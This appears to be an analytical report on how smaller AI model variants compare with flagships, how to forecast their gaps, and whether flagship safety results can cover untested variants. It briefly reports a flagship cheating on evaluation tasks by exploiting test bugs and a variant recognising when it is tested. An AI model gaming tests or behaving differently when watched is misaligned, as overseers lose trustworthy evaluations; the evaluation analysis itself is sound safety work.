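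Launch figures sometimes give little information about the gap between a smaller model and the flagship. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports two of OpenAI's claims about GPT-6.1 Terra, released on October 26. The first is that Terra does computer tasks more than three times faster than GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The second is about accuracy and compares Terra only with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra. The error rate on an internal benchmark fell from 53.6 to 16.7 percent, which is a large improvement but doesn't show how far Terra is behind Astra.

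### Gaps by kind of task

Smaller models trail most consistently at recalling facts. On SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26.9 percent and Pro scored 54.0, but Flash was less than 4 points behind on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. In the medical results, the larger models led by 10.8 points on MedMCQA, whose questions typically ask for a single fact, but by only 1.3 on PubMedQA, which asks whether a study's abstract supports a conclusion. One likely reason is that the abstract supplies most of the facts the model needs.

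PubMedQA may be bad at separating models, though. The best score in 2026 was 81.6 percent, hardly more than the 81.2 percent that GPT-4 got in 2023. All twelve models in the main comparison missed the same 42 of the 500 questions, some of which may have wrong or debatable official answers.

The larger models had their biggest lead, 13.4 points, on MedBullets, a set of clinical cases written to prepare doctors for exams. To answer correctly, a model has to recall facts and combine a patient's history, symptoms and test results. The lead fits Lin and Huang's finding that larger models are better at using several conditions at once, but the medical study doesn't measure that skill separately from knowledge.

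Gaps are often smaller in programming. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Terra at 69.6 percent on DeepSWE v1.1, and the July card lists GPT-5.6 Luna at 67 percent. A program can check whether code works, so a developer can easily give even a small model a lot of reinforcement learning on such tasks. But the same two models differ by almost 9 points on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests closely related work.

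Smaller models have both trailed and beaten flagships on unfamiliar puzzles and long documents. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Gemini 3.5 Flash was 5 points behind the older 3.1 Pro, but Gemini 3 Flash had been 2.5 points ahead of 3 Pro. On long documents, 3.5 Flash trailed 3.1 Pro by 7.6 points in May, but 3.6 Flash led 3.1 Pro by 6.9 points in July. Since one update removed the long-document weakness, it probably had more to do with training than with size.

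### Same family, different tasks solved

Two models with similar scores can solve different tasks. Together AI's *GLM-5.3 vs. GLM-5.3 Flash on DeepSWE* (2026) compares a large open model with its distilled variant on 113 software tasks, with four attempts at nearly every task. Together AI sells access to models, so it has a commercial interest in which ones developers choose, but it used the benchmark's published record of each attempt.

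| Result | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 69.0% | 63.4% |
| Tasks solved at least once in four attempts | 87.6% | 85.0% |
| Tasks solved on every attempt | 48 | 39 |
| Tasks never solved | 14 | 17 |
| Attempts that broke a working feature | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| Cost per attempt | $3.99 | $0.24 |

Both models solved 93 of the tasks at least once. The full model alone solved six more, Flash alone solved three, and neither solved the other 11. Flash also succeeded every time on 15 tasks that the full model solved only sometimes. It scored higher on Python tasks (71 percent to 66) and on concurrency and durability (70 to 62), while the full model scored higher in the other four programming languages.

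The full model may have failed by chance on the three tasks that only Flash solved. A model that solves a task one time in five will fail four attempts in a row 41 percent of the time, so these results don't prove that Flash has abilities the full model lacks. Still, a team that tested only the full model would have recorded those three tasks as ones that no model in the family could solve.

Together AI concludes that distillation reduced Flash's reliability more than its ability, and the results support this fairly well. Of the 48 tasks that the full model always solved, Flash solved every one at least once but only half on all four attempts.

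The evidence is much weaker for a second conclusion, that Flash has lost the ability to turn extra effort into success. On tasks that a model solved only sometimes, Together AI checked whether the successful attempts took more steps than the failed ones. They did on 61 percent of these tasks for the full model (roughly 31 of 51) and 46 percent for Flash (roughly 26 of 57). Neither result is far enough from half to rule out chance.

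The most useful finding for buyers is that the two models work well together. Together AI calculates that trying Flash first, and the full model only when Flash fails, would solve 80.9 percent of tasks at $1.70 each. Two attempts by the full model would solve 81.1 percent, at about $5.23 each if the second attempt ran only after a failure. Both estimates hold only if the buyer's own tests catch every wrong answer, which few real test suites do.

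### Giving a smaller model written instructions

A user can sometimes make up for a variant's weaknesses by telling it how to do the job. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* with about 500 "skills", which are sets of written instructions for a particular kind of work. One, for example, tells the model to use the current commands for a popular AI website instead of outdated ones. They generated about 1,000 tasks from the skills and had 19 models attempt each with and without the instructions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the results, basing half of each score on completing the task and half on doing it the way the instructions describe.

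With instructions, GPT-5.4 mini scored 84.5 and the full GPT-5.4 scored 88.2. Shaposhnikov and colleagues present this as evidence that instructions close the gap between a cheap model and its flagship. But the two models were already close without instructions, at 69.7 and 74.2, and in other families the gap grew:

| Pair | Gap without instructions | Gap with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
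| GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 | 11.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Pro | 12.1 | 17.1 |

Instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's instruction-following score by almost 30 points, from 51.9 to 81.5, but raised Flash-Lite's by only about 21, from 37.3 to 58.1. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the OpenAI models, also gained almost 30 points, so small models aren't always worse at using instructions.

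GPT-5.4 mini with instructions also beat the full GPT-5.4 without them, by 84.5 to 74.2. Most of that lead came from points the full model lost for ignoring conventions it had never seen. On task completion, which is the fairer comparison, mini with instructions scored 94.5 and the full model without them scored 92.0. Shaposhnikov and colleagues work for Tessl, which runs a registry of skills, so they have an interest in showing that skills help. Their results still suggest that a team that tests a variant without instructions may underestimate what the variant can do for a user who writes good ones.

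The same experiment is another outside test of Gemini 3.5 Flash against the older 3.1 Pro. With instructions, Flash scored 88.6 and Pro 88.5, but Flash cost more per task ($1.19 against $0.70) and took slightly longer (3.7 minutes against 3.5).

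## Predicting the gap from earlier versions

If the last variant was less capable than its flagship, the next one probably will be too, but the size of past gaps doesn't reliably predict the size of the next. In thirteen pairs of models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the flagship had the higher overall ability score in twelve. But predictions of each gap based on earlier ones were off by an average of 2.6 points, when the average gap was only 3.3 points.

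### Three ways to carry a gap forward

Suppose an old flagship solved 60 percent of a benchmark and its variant solved 45 percent. A new flagship solves 85 percent, and nobody has tested its variant.

The points rule assumes that the variant will again be 15 points behind, so it predicts 70 percent. The rule is easy to apply, but it fails near the ends of the scale. If the new flagship had solved only 10 percent, the rule would predict −5 percent for the variant.

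The log-odds rule avoids this by comparing odds, which are successes divided by failures. The old flagship's odds were 60/40, or 1.5, and the old variant's were 45/55, or 0.82, so the flagship's odds were 1.83 times as high. The new flagship's odds are 85/15, or 5.67. Dividing by 1.83 gives predicted odds of 3.09 for the new variant, or a score of about 76 percent. (The rule is called log-odds because dividing the odds by 1.83 is the same as subtracting 0.61 from their natural logarithm.) If the new flagship scored 10 percent, the rule would predict 5.7 percent for the new variant, and if it scored 97 percent, the rule would predict 94.6 percent.

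The log-odds rule needs a correction if a model can answer correctly by guessing. With four answer options, random guessing scores 25 percent on average. Removing that share before computing the odds and restoring it afterward lowers the prediction in the example from 76 percent to 72.

The ability rule uses many benchmarks instead of one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give every model a single ability score and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, all fitted together:

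$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)$$

- p is the model's score on the benchmark, as a fraction.
- C is the model's ability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability.

One can predict a new variant's score by subtracting the old gap in ability from the new flagship's ability and converting the result into a score. Say the old flagship's ability was 140, the old variant's was 136 and the new flagship's is 150. Under the ability rule, the new variant's ability should be 146, four points below the new flagship's. The old and new flagships' scores of 60 and 85 percent imply a slope of 0.133 and a difficulty of about 137 for this benchmark, so a model with an ability of 146 should score about 77 percent.

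| New flagship's score | Points rule | Log-odds rule | Ability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 70% | 76% | 77% |

The log-odds and ability rules nearly agree here because, on any one benchmark, a fixed gap in ability is a fixed gap in log-odds. They differ when a result is out of line with the rest. An ability of 136 implies a score of 47 percent for the old variant, but it scored 45. The ability rule treats the missing 2 points as noise, while the log-odds rule carries them into the next prediction.

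The formula also explains why the same two models can be far apart on one benchmark and close on another. If the slope is 0.1 per point of ability, a variant 3 points less able than a flagship scoring 50 percent will score 43 percent. If the slope is 0.3, it will score 29 percent.

### The two simple rules on real scores

Google's scores for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 are enough to try the points and log-odds rules. The first three rows of the table show predictions of Gemini 3 Flash's scores from Gemini 3 Pro's scores and the gaps in the 2.5 family. The last two rows show predictions for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made in the same way from Gemini 3 Flash. The Flash-Lite scores come from The Decoder's *Google's fastest and cheapest model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got smarter*.

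| Model and test | Points rule (%) | Log-odds rule (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash, GPQA Diamond | 88.3 | 89.6 | 90.4 |
| 3 Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 65.5 | 67.5 | 78.0 |
| 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 26.9 | 21.2 | 33.7 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA Diamond | 74.3 | 79.7 | 86.9 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite, Humanity's Last Exam | 29.6 | 23.4 | 16.0 |

The log-odds rule was closer in four of the five cases, with an average error of 7.7 points against 9.5 for the points rule, but even the log-odds rule is too inaccurate to be much use. On SWE-bench Verified, both rules predicted that Flash would score about 10 points below Pro, but it scored slightly higher.

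In the Flash-Lite rows, both rules predicted too low a score on GPQA Diamond and too high a score on Humanity's Last Exam. No single correction to the overall gap between Flash and Flash-Lite would fix both errors, so a general ability score couldn't have predicted both results either.

### Is there a general ability to predict?

The ability rule only makes sense if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found this pattern in the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on common benchmarks. They looked for a few underlying measures that could reproduce the scores. One measure accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation between models, and three accounted for about 97 percent. The main one was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, while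 the other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming.

Within a family, the main measure rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore predict a difficult test from a model's scores on easier ones, and don't need to know its size or training:

$$\ln\frac{E}{1-E} = \beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha$$

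Here E is the model's error rate on the difficult test, the three S values are its underlying abilities, and the other constants come from models already tested on it.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to 47 weaker models and checked them on 30 stronger ones. The predictions were good even for tasks such as unscrambling words, where models seem to go suddenly from failing to succeeding. On two tests of multi-step work with tools, they predicted GPT-4's scores accurately from much weaker models. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 models released since, including one with 405 billion parameters. The formulas still predicted well, which is better evidence than a good fit to old data.

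This method can save the cost of an expensive test on a variant, but it can't predict anything about the variant until someone has tested it on the easier benchmarks.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, try to predict models that nobody has trained yet. In their formula, each underlying skill depends on the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D:

$$\text{skill} = a_{\text{family}} + \beta_1\ln N + \beta_2\ln D + \beta_3\ln N\,\ln D$$

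The first term is specific to the family and accounts for everything else about its training, such as data quality. The three β constants are the same for all families, so testing one model is enough to estimate the first term for its whole family.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks and model families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2. They gave the formula results from only the smallest model in a family and used it to predict the results of the larger ones. Its errors were similar to or lower than those of the alternatives, which included a version of Ruan and colleagues' method adapted to the same task.

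The formula also shows when a gap should stay constant. If flagship and variant belong to the same family in this sense, the family term cancels when one subtracts one skill from the other. With equal training data, what remains is

$$\text{gap} = (\beta_1 + \beta_3\ln D)\,\ln\frac{N_{\text{flagship}}}{N_{\text{variant}}}$$

The gap between the smaller and larger models stays about the same from one generation to the next if the developer keeps the same size ratio, amount of data and training method for both models. Outsiders usually can't check any of these for a closed model.

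Commercial variants often break the last condition. Maia Polo and colleagues place the same model before and after instruction training in different families, because post-training changes how size translates into skill. A distilled variant differs from its flagship at least as much. For much the same reason, Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out when they estimate how ability depends on compute. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the most accurate version of their method may fail on models very unlike those it was fitted to.

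### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the method of Ho and colleagues for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates with new models. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a model completing tasks that take people twice as long.

In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Model ability and benchmark difficulty and slope together explained 81 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71 percent on those with more than 25. Claude models consistently did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test of recognizing places from pictures, and Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

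Those figures measure how well the formula matches the scores used to fit it. For a fairer test, Ho and colleagues used about 60 percent of the models to relate ability to the length of task a model can complete, then checked that relationship on the rest. Ability, which combines many benchmarks, explained 85 percent of the variation in task length, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified on its own predicted task length less well than using no benchmark at all.

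Predicting future models was harder. Extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the best models of the following year, because developers began training models to reason at length. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose a difficult date to forecast from, but training methods change often, so a buyer predicting the next variant could face the same problem.

### A backtest on three families

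A backtest applies a forecasting rule to past data, using at each step only what a forecaster would have known then. Under the rule tested in the table, the predicted gap in ability scores is the average of all earlier gaps in the same family. The pairs compared are Google's Pro and Flash, OpenAI's main model and its "mini", and Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet. All scores come from a single 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index, which runs to June.

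| Generation | Flagship | Variant | Gap | Predicted gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, May 2024 | 127.12 | 122.32 | 4.80 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5, September 2024 | 132.71 | 130.35 | 2.36 | 4.80 | −2.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 135.63 | 135.80 | −0.17 | 3.58 | −3.75 |
| Gemini 2.5, June 2025 | 146.17 | 140.31 | 5.86 | 2.33 | +3.53 |
| Gemini 3 | 153.43 | 150.71 | 2.72 | 3.21 | −0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 128.78 | 126.87 | 1.91 | – | – |
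| GPT-4.1 | 137.52 | 135.79 | 1.73 | 1.91 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 145.83 | 4.17 | 1.82 | +2.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.22 | 148.96 | 7.26 | 2.60 | +4.66 |
| Claude 3 | 126.86 | 119.69 | 7.17 | – | – |
| Claude 4 | 143.10 | 142.32 | 0.78 | 7.17 | −6.39 |
| Claude 4.5 | 149.62 | 146.85 | 2.77 | 3.98 | −1.21 |
| Claude 4.6 | 155.55 | 153.41 | 2.14 | 3.57 | −1.43 |

The ten predictions were off by 2.64 points on average. Assuming that each gap would equal the previous one gave an average error of 2.89 points, and assuming no gap gave 3.00. Using a family's history therefore reduced the error by only about an eighth compared with assuming no gap.

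The direction of the gap was much easier to predict than its size. The flagship was ahead in every pair except Gemini 2.0, where the two models were practically tied.

The gap between the Gemini 2.5 models would shrink from 5.86 to 0.30 if we used their May 2025 versions instead of the June ones. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro between 150.9 and 160.4 and Gemini 3 Flash between 146.1 and 157.9, so the ranges mostly overlap. Some of the error probably shifts both scores in the same direction, which would make the gap more certain than either score. But Epoch AI requires only four benchmark results per model and acknowledges in its launch discussion that its coverage of smaller models is patchier.

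Mixing editions of the index would make predictions even less reliable, because Epoch AI refits every score when new results arrive. GPT-5 mini scores 145.83 in the table above but 141.96 in another Epoch AI dataset. If GPT-5 scored 150 in both, as the scale is designed to ensure, its lead over GPT-5 mini was about 4 points in the table and 8 in the other dataset, although neither model had changed.

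### Why a short history gives a wide interval

A 95 percent prediction interval is a range that should contain the next gap 19 times out of 20. For n earlier gaps with average g and standard deviation s, it is

$$g \pm t\, s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

The multiplier t is larger when there are fewer gaps, because a few gaps give only a rough idea of how much gaps vary. It is 12.7 for two gaps, 3.18 for four and 2.18 for thirteen, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of gaps grows.

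If four earlier gaps were 6, 3, 8 and 1 points, their average is 4.5 and their standard deviation is 3.11, so the interval is 4.5 ± 3.18 × 3.11 × 1.118, or about −7 to 16. A negative gap means the variant is ahead. The flagship won all four times, but the variant still has about a one in seven chance of being ahead next time.

The gaps in the backtest give similar results:

| Family | Number of gaps | Average gap | 95% interval for the next gap |
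|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5 | 3.1 | −4.0 to 10.2 |
| GPT | 4 | 3.8 | −5.4 to 12.9 |
| Claude | 4 | 3.2 | −6.6 to 13.0 |
| All three together | 13 | 3.3 | −1.9 to 8.6 |

Combining the families narrows the interval a lot and puts the chance of a reversal at about 10 percent. This assumes that gaps vary in the same way at all three companies. The companies' average gaps are close enough to make that plausible, but thirteen gaps are too few to confirm it.

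More data from earlier versions would narrow the interval, but even if we knew the average and spread exactly, it would still run from about −1 to 8, because the gap itself varies from one generation to the next.

The formula also assumes that the gaps are independent and follow a bell-shaped distribution that doesn't change over time. OpenAI's gaps are a reason to doubt this. The first two, 1.91 and 1.73, happened to be so close that the formula gave an interval of only −0.2 to 3.8 for the third. The third gap was actually 4.17, and the fourth was even larger.

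### Why the gap changes

Developers often release the flagship and the variant at different times, which can affect the gap between them. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the average gap of 3.3 points equals less than three months of progress. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out exactly three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored 154.89 to Pro's 155.07. The gap can widen when the flagship comes out later. Claude Opus 4.5 came out eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5, which could account for about 2 of the 2.8 points between them.

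Sometimes a developer never releases the matching flagship. The backtest skips Claude 3.5 and 3.7 because the index has a Sonnet for each but no Opus. A forecaster who kept comparing new Sonnets with Claude 3 Opus would have found Sonnet 3 points ahead in June 2024 and 15 points ahead by February 2025, far outside any interval above. Google's Flash and Pro version numbers don't always match either. Google DeepMind built Gemini 3.7 Flash from 3.6 Flash in August 2026 and still used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the Pro comparison in its safety tests.

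A comparison can mix generations even when the version numbers match. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39 points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and "DeepSeek V4.1 Pro" 36. This apparent reversal within one generation may well be a comparison of a new Flash with an older Pro, because Artificial Analysis lists the same score of 36 for the August version of V4 Pro.

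A prediction from earlier versions assumes that the next variant will have the same role. Between versions 2.5 and 3.1, Google raised Flash-Lite's output price from $0.40 to $1.50 per million tokens, and the model's Intelligence Index score rose from 22 to 34. On GPQA Diamond, Flash-Lite had been 16 points behind Flash in the 2.5 generation, but the new version was only 3.5 points behind Gemini 3 Flash. The price increase took Flash-Lite much of the way to the old Flash's $2.50, so a forecast based on the cheaper version no longer applied.

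Anthropic's smallest model, Haiku, became far better between versions 4.5 and 5.5, even though its price fell sharply. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, 量子位 reports that Haiku 4.5 scored 15.7 percent at its highest setting and Haiku 5.5 scored 42.0 percent at its lowest.

Haiku 5.5 was also the first Haiku with adjustable reasoning effort. Its OSWorld score rises to 72.4 percent at the highest setting, so its gap to any flagship can vary by as much as 30 points with the setting. It was still far behind the next model up on difficult command-line work, scoring 39.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 compared with 70.6 percent for Sonnet 5.5.

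OpenAI replaced its "mini" and "nano" tiers with Terra and Luna. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra was 4 points behind Sol on the Intelligence Index, and Luna was 8 points behind. Anyone extending the "mini" series had to decide which of the two was its successor, and choosing Luna over Terra would double the gap. Box compares Terra with the earlier minis, which settles which model is the successor but doesn't show whether OpenAI made Terra in the same way.

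**Benchmark ceilings.** As scores approach 100 percent, the gap in points shrinks even if the difference in ability doesn't. Epoch AI warns that scores near 0 or 100 percent are poor evidence of which model is more capable. The log-odds rule only partly corrects for this. If faulty questions limit the highest possible score to, say, 95 percent, the rule would still predict a gap between two models that have both reached that limit. Near the limit, a few questions can also change the odds a lot. If a flagship scores 98 percent on a 100-question test, one more mistake cuts its odds of a correct answer from 49 to 1 to about 32 to 1.

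When models score near the maximum on a test, index owners replace it with a harder one, which makes new index scores incomparable with old ones. Artificial Analysis replaced three tests in version 4.0 of its index, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, as The Decoder reported. After later changes, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 59 in July 2026 to 47 on version 4.3 in September, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 57 in the spring to 46 in Artificial Analysis' June results (2026). These drops of 11 and 12 points, with no change in the models, are larger than the gaps a forecaster is trying to predict, so a forecaster can't combine scores from different versions of the index.

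A developer may try a new training method on one member of a model family first, which can put a smaller model ahead of a larger one. In Epoch AI's table, Grok-3 mini scores 141.05 and the much larger Grok 3 scores 139.06. Reasoning is the likely explanation, since the table lists low and high reasoning effort for the mini and no effort setting for Grok 3. Such a lead can disappear quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. The small o1-mini scored 136.56 and o1-preview scored 135.85, but the full o1 reached 142.74 three months later. Post-training can also change the order after release, as it did when DeepSeek's July Flash overtook the April Pro.

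### When the prediction is still useful

An estimate from earlier versions is good enough for deciding what to test first. A buyer who needs the best average performance should start with the flagship, since it was ahead in twelve of the thirteen pairs. A buyer who wants to save money can use the size of the usual gap to judge whether the variant is worth trying.

The estimate is most reliable when the developer releases both models within a few weeks of each other, keeps their prices and roles about the same, and describes no major change in training. The scores should come from one version of one index, or from a benchmark on which both models score well away from 0 and 100 percent. The estimate is least reliable for a single skill, as the Flash-Lite scores showed.

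Once the variant is on sale, running a few inexpensive benchmarks will usually improve the estimate more than adding another year of data on earlier versions. Ruan and colleagues' results suggest that benchmark scores can predict performance on a more expensive test reasonably well. The scores also reflect the developer's changes to the variant, though they may miss a skill that the developer trained unusually hard.

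The width of the interval matters most when a decision depends on a fixed level of ability. Suppose a new flagship scores 165 on Epoch AI's index. The forecast based on all thirteen gaps is that its variant will score about 162, with a range of 156 to 167. If a job needs the general ability of a model that scores 150, the buyer can reasonably expect the variant to manage it. If the job needs 163, the variant could score above or below that level, so the buyer has to test it.

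## Applying a flagship's safety results to a variant that was not tested

A developer can reasonably apply a flagship's safety results to an untested variant if the flagship stayed far below the capability threshold. If the flagship came close, a variant with a lower average score could still cross the threshold by being slightly better at one dangerous skill. Google and OpenAI have both applied flagship results to untested variants since late 2025, with very different amounts of evidence.

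### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The reference model stayed below the threshold with room to spare.
2. The variant is no more capable than the reference model in the domain that the threshold covers, such as hacking or biological weapons.
3. Testers elicited both models equally well. Elicitation is the work of bringing out the best performance a model can give, for example by trying different prompts and tools.

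If all three are true, the variant is below the threshold too. In practice nobody knows exactly how capable either model is, so the room to spare has to cover the uncertainty:

$$r + e + d < T$$

- r is the reference model's score on a test of the dangerous skill.
- e is how much higher it might have scored with better elicitation.
- d is the largest advantage the variant might have when both models perform at their best.
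- T is the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 60 percent on a hacking test and the flagship scored 45. If better elicitation could add 5 points and the variant might be 6 points better than the flagship, the variant could reach 56, which is below the threshold. If the flagship had scored 52, the variant could reach 63, and the developer would have to test it.

A developer usually estimates d from ordinary benchmarks run on both models. If the harness suits the flagship better, the variant looks weaker than it is and the estimate of d is too low. The same happens if the variant gets less time, as Terra may have on ExploitGym.

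### How the premises can fail

It can be hard to measure how far a reference model is from a threshold. To see whether GPT-5.6 Sol reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI had it search for flaws in widely used, well-defended programs, including browsers, for days. Sol found credible memory flaws and built parts of attacks, but never a complete one. On one flaw, it got further than GPT-5.5, which had only crashed the program. Sol clearly failed the test, but the result doesn't show how much better a model would need to be to pass.

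The flagship's score may also be unreliable. METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own, found that Sol cheated unusually often on METR's software tasks, such as by exploiting bugs in the tests. METR therefore didn't consider the score robust. It instead used other test results and information from OpenAI to judge that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. That judgment may well be right, but a developer can't apply a score to a variant if it isn't reliable for the flagship.

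A cheaper model can be more capable than the flagship in a domain that matters for safety. In December 2024, OpenAI rated o1, its larger reasoning model, Low for autonomy. The next month it rated o3-mini Medium, because o3-mini was better at coding and research engineering. Applying o1's rating to o3-mini would therefore have understated its autonomy risk. o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to be rated Medium for autonomy, but OpenAI could still release it because its rules at the time allowed the release of models with that rating.

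Refusals often make elicitation unequal. GPT-5.4 scored 65 percent on OpenAI's 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, but 83.8 percent when OpenAI counted its refusals and partial answers as correct. Its actual knowledge is somewhere between the two scores. A variant that refuses more often than its flagship can therefore look much less capable than it is, unless the tester removes its safeguards or adjusts the score for refusals.

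### The case for not testing every variant

Full safety tests take a long time. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI models, gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests of serious risks. Google published model cards for five Flash and Flash-Lite models between May and September 2026. If each model had taken a month to test, its safety team would have been testing Flash models almost continuously.

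Some tests also need specialists who are hard to find. To test whether a model can help with biological weapons, a developer may ask specialists to work through an attack plan with it, stage by stage. Their time is probably better spent testing a new flagship than a variant that is weaker on every benchmark.

A developer would often learn little from testing the variant too. On the protein-binding test described earlier, for example, Luna would have to be about four times as successful as Sol to reach OpenAI's warning level. If a flagship has already crossed a threshold, the developer can give its variants the same safeguards without testing them. The worst likely result is that some variants refuse more legitimate requests than they need to.

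These are good reasons not to repeat every test on a variant, but weaker reasons to run none, because automated benchmarks cost a small fraction of what a study with specialists does.

### Google's Flash models

Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. Below each is an alert threshold, which works as an early warning that a model may be getting close. Google has used different evidence for different Flash models:

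| Model | Date of card | Basis for the safety decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Results for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Its own tests |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Results for Gemini 3.7 Flash |

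In December 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Flash was unlikely to reach any critical level because it was "less capable" than Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached none. This argument uses a claim about general capability to support one about specific dangerous skills. The two models have a lot in common because Google built Flash from Pro. But Flash had beaten Pro on SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-2, and Flash's model card gives no scores for it in any of the dangerous domains.

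The reasoning in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) is better because it compares the models in the domains that matter for safety. Google acknowledges that 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding" but claims that it has no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance in those domains compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, which left less room for error, so Google ran additional cyber tests on 3.5 Flash. It found the model below the critical level, though the card doesn't name the tests or give scores.

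Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) repeats this reasoning almost word for word but mentions no additional cyber tests. Its benchmark table compares Flash-Lite with three other small models but omits Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reference model, so a reader can't check the claim there. The assumption is still safer for Flash-Lite than for 3.5 Flash, because Flash-Lite scored almost 20 points lower than 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

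Google DeepMind then tested Gemini 3.7 Flash itself. The model reached no critical level, but the tests found several things that results for Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't have shown:

- **Weapons.** Some specialists got accurate, usable information from the model at every stage of both attack scenarios in the test. This put it at the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google placed it below the critical level because average scores were modest and the specialists had to steer it to get certain details.
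- **Cybersecurity.** The model reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.
- **Situational awareness.** This is a model's ability to work out what situation it is in. Gemini 3.7 Flash was better at it than 3.1 Pro, and could correctly tell when it was in a test, though it couldn't get around the test's restrictions.

Situational awareness also affects how much testers can trust the other results. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently, so testers can be less sure that they have seen its best performance.

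The August results make Google's earlier decisions look better in hindsight. Gemini 3.7 Flash is much stronger than Gemini 3 Flash and still reached no critical level, so the older model very probably didn't either. But Google could not have known this in December, and it used a newer version of its safety rules in August.

In September, Google went back to relying on another model's results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) claims no material increase over 3.7 Flash in the domains covered by Google's safety rules, and concludes that 3.8 Flash is unlikely to reach any critical level. The two models are closely related: Google built one from the other and released them about a month apart. But 3.7 Flash had already reached the alert threshold in two domains, which left little margin below the critical level. The card also claims "performance advancements across software engineering",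 a skill closely related to hacking and to AI research. It mentions "assessments" but describes none. In May, Google had reported additional tests when only the cyber alert was at issue.

### How small increases add up

A rule that permits small increases can allow a large one if each new model becomes the reference for the next. Suppose the threshold is 60 percent, the first model scored 48 in a full test, and a developer skips the full test for any model that is at most 3 points better than the one before. The next four models could score 51, 54, 57 and 60, so the last would reach the threshold without a full test. If the developer always compared new models with the first one, any model that scored above 51 would need a full test.

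Google's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 show how this could happen. It isn't a safety test, but it measures command-line skills that are also useful in hacking:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | Gain over the row above | Gain over Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 78.0 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 7.8 | 12.0 |

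A tester might have dismissed either of the first two gains as too small to matter. Biology scores can also rise quickly. Scores on LABBench2, a test of real biology research tasks, rose from 76.1 percent for 3.6 Flash to 82.1 percent for 3.7 Flash.

Google had tested each of the reference models named above. But if it used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the reference for a later model without first testing 3.8 Flash, the safety decision for the later model would rely on a model that was never tested.

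### GPT-5.6: High for all three, Critical tests on Sol

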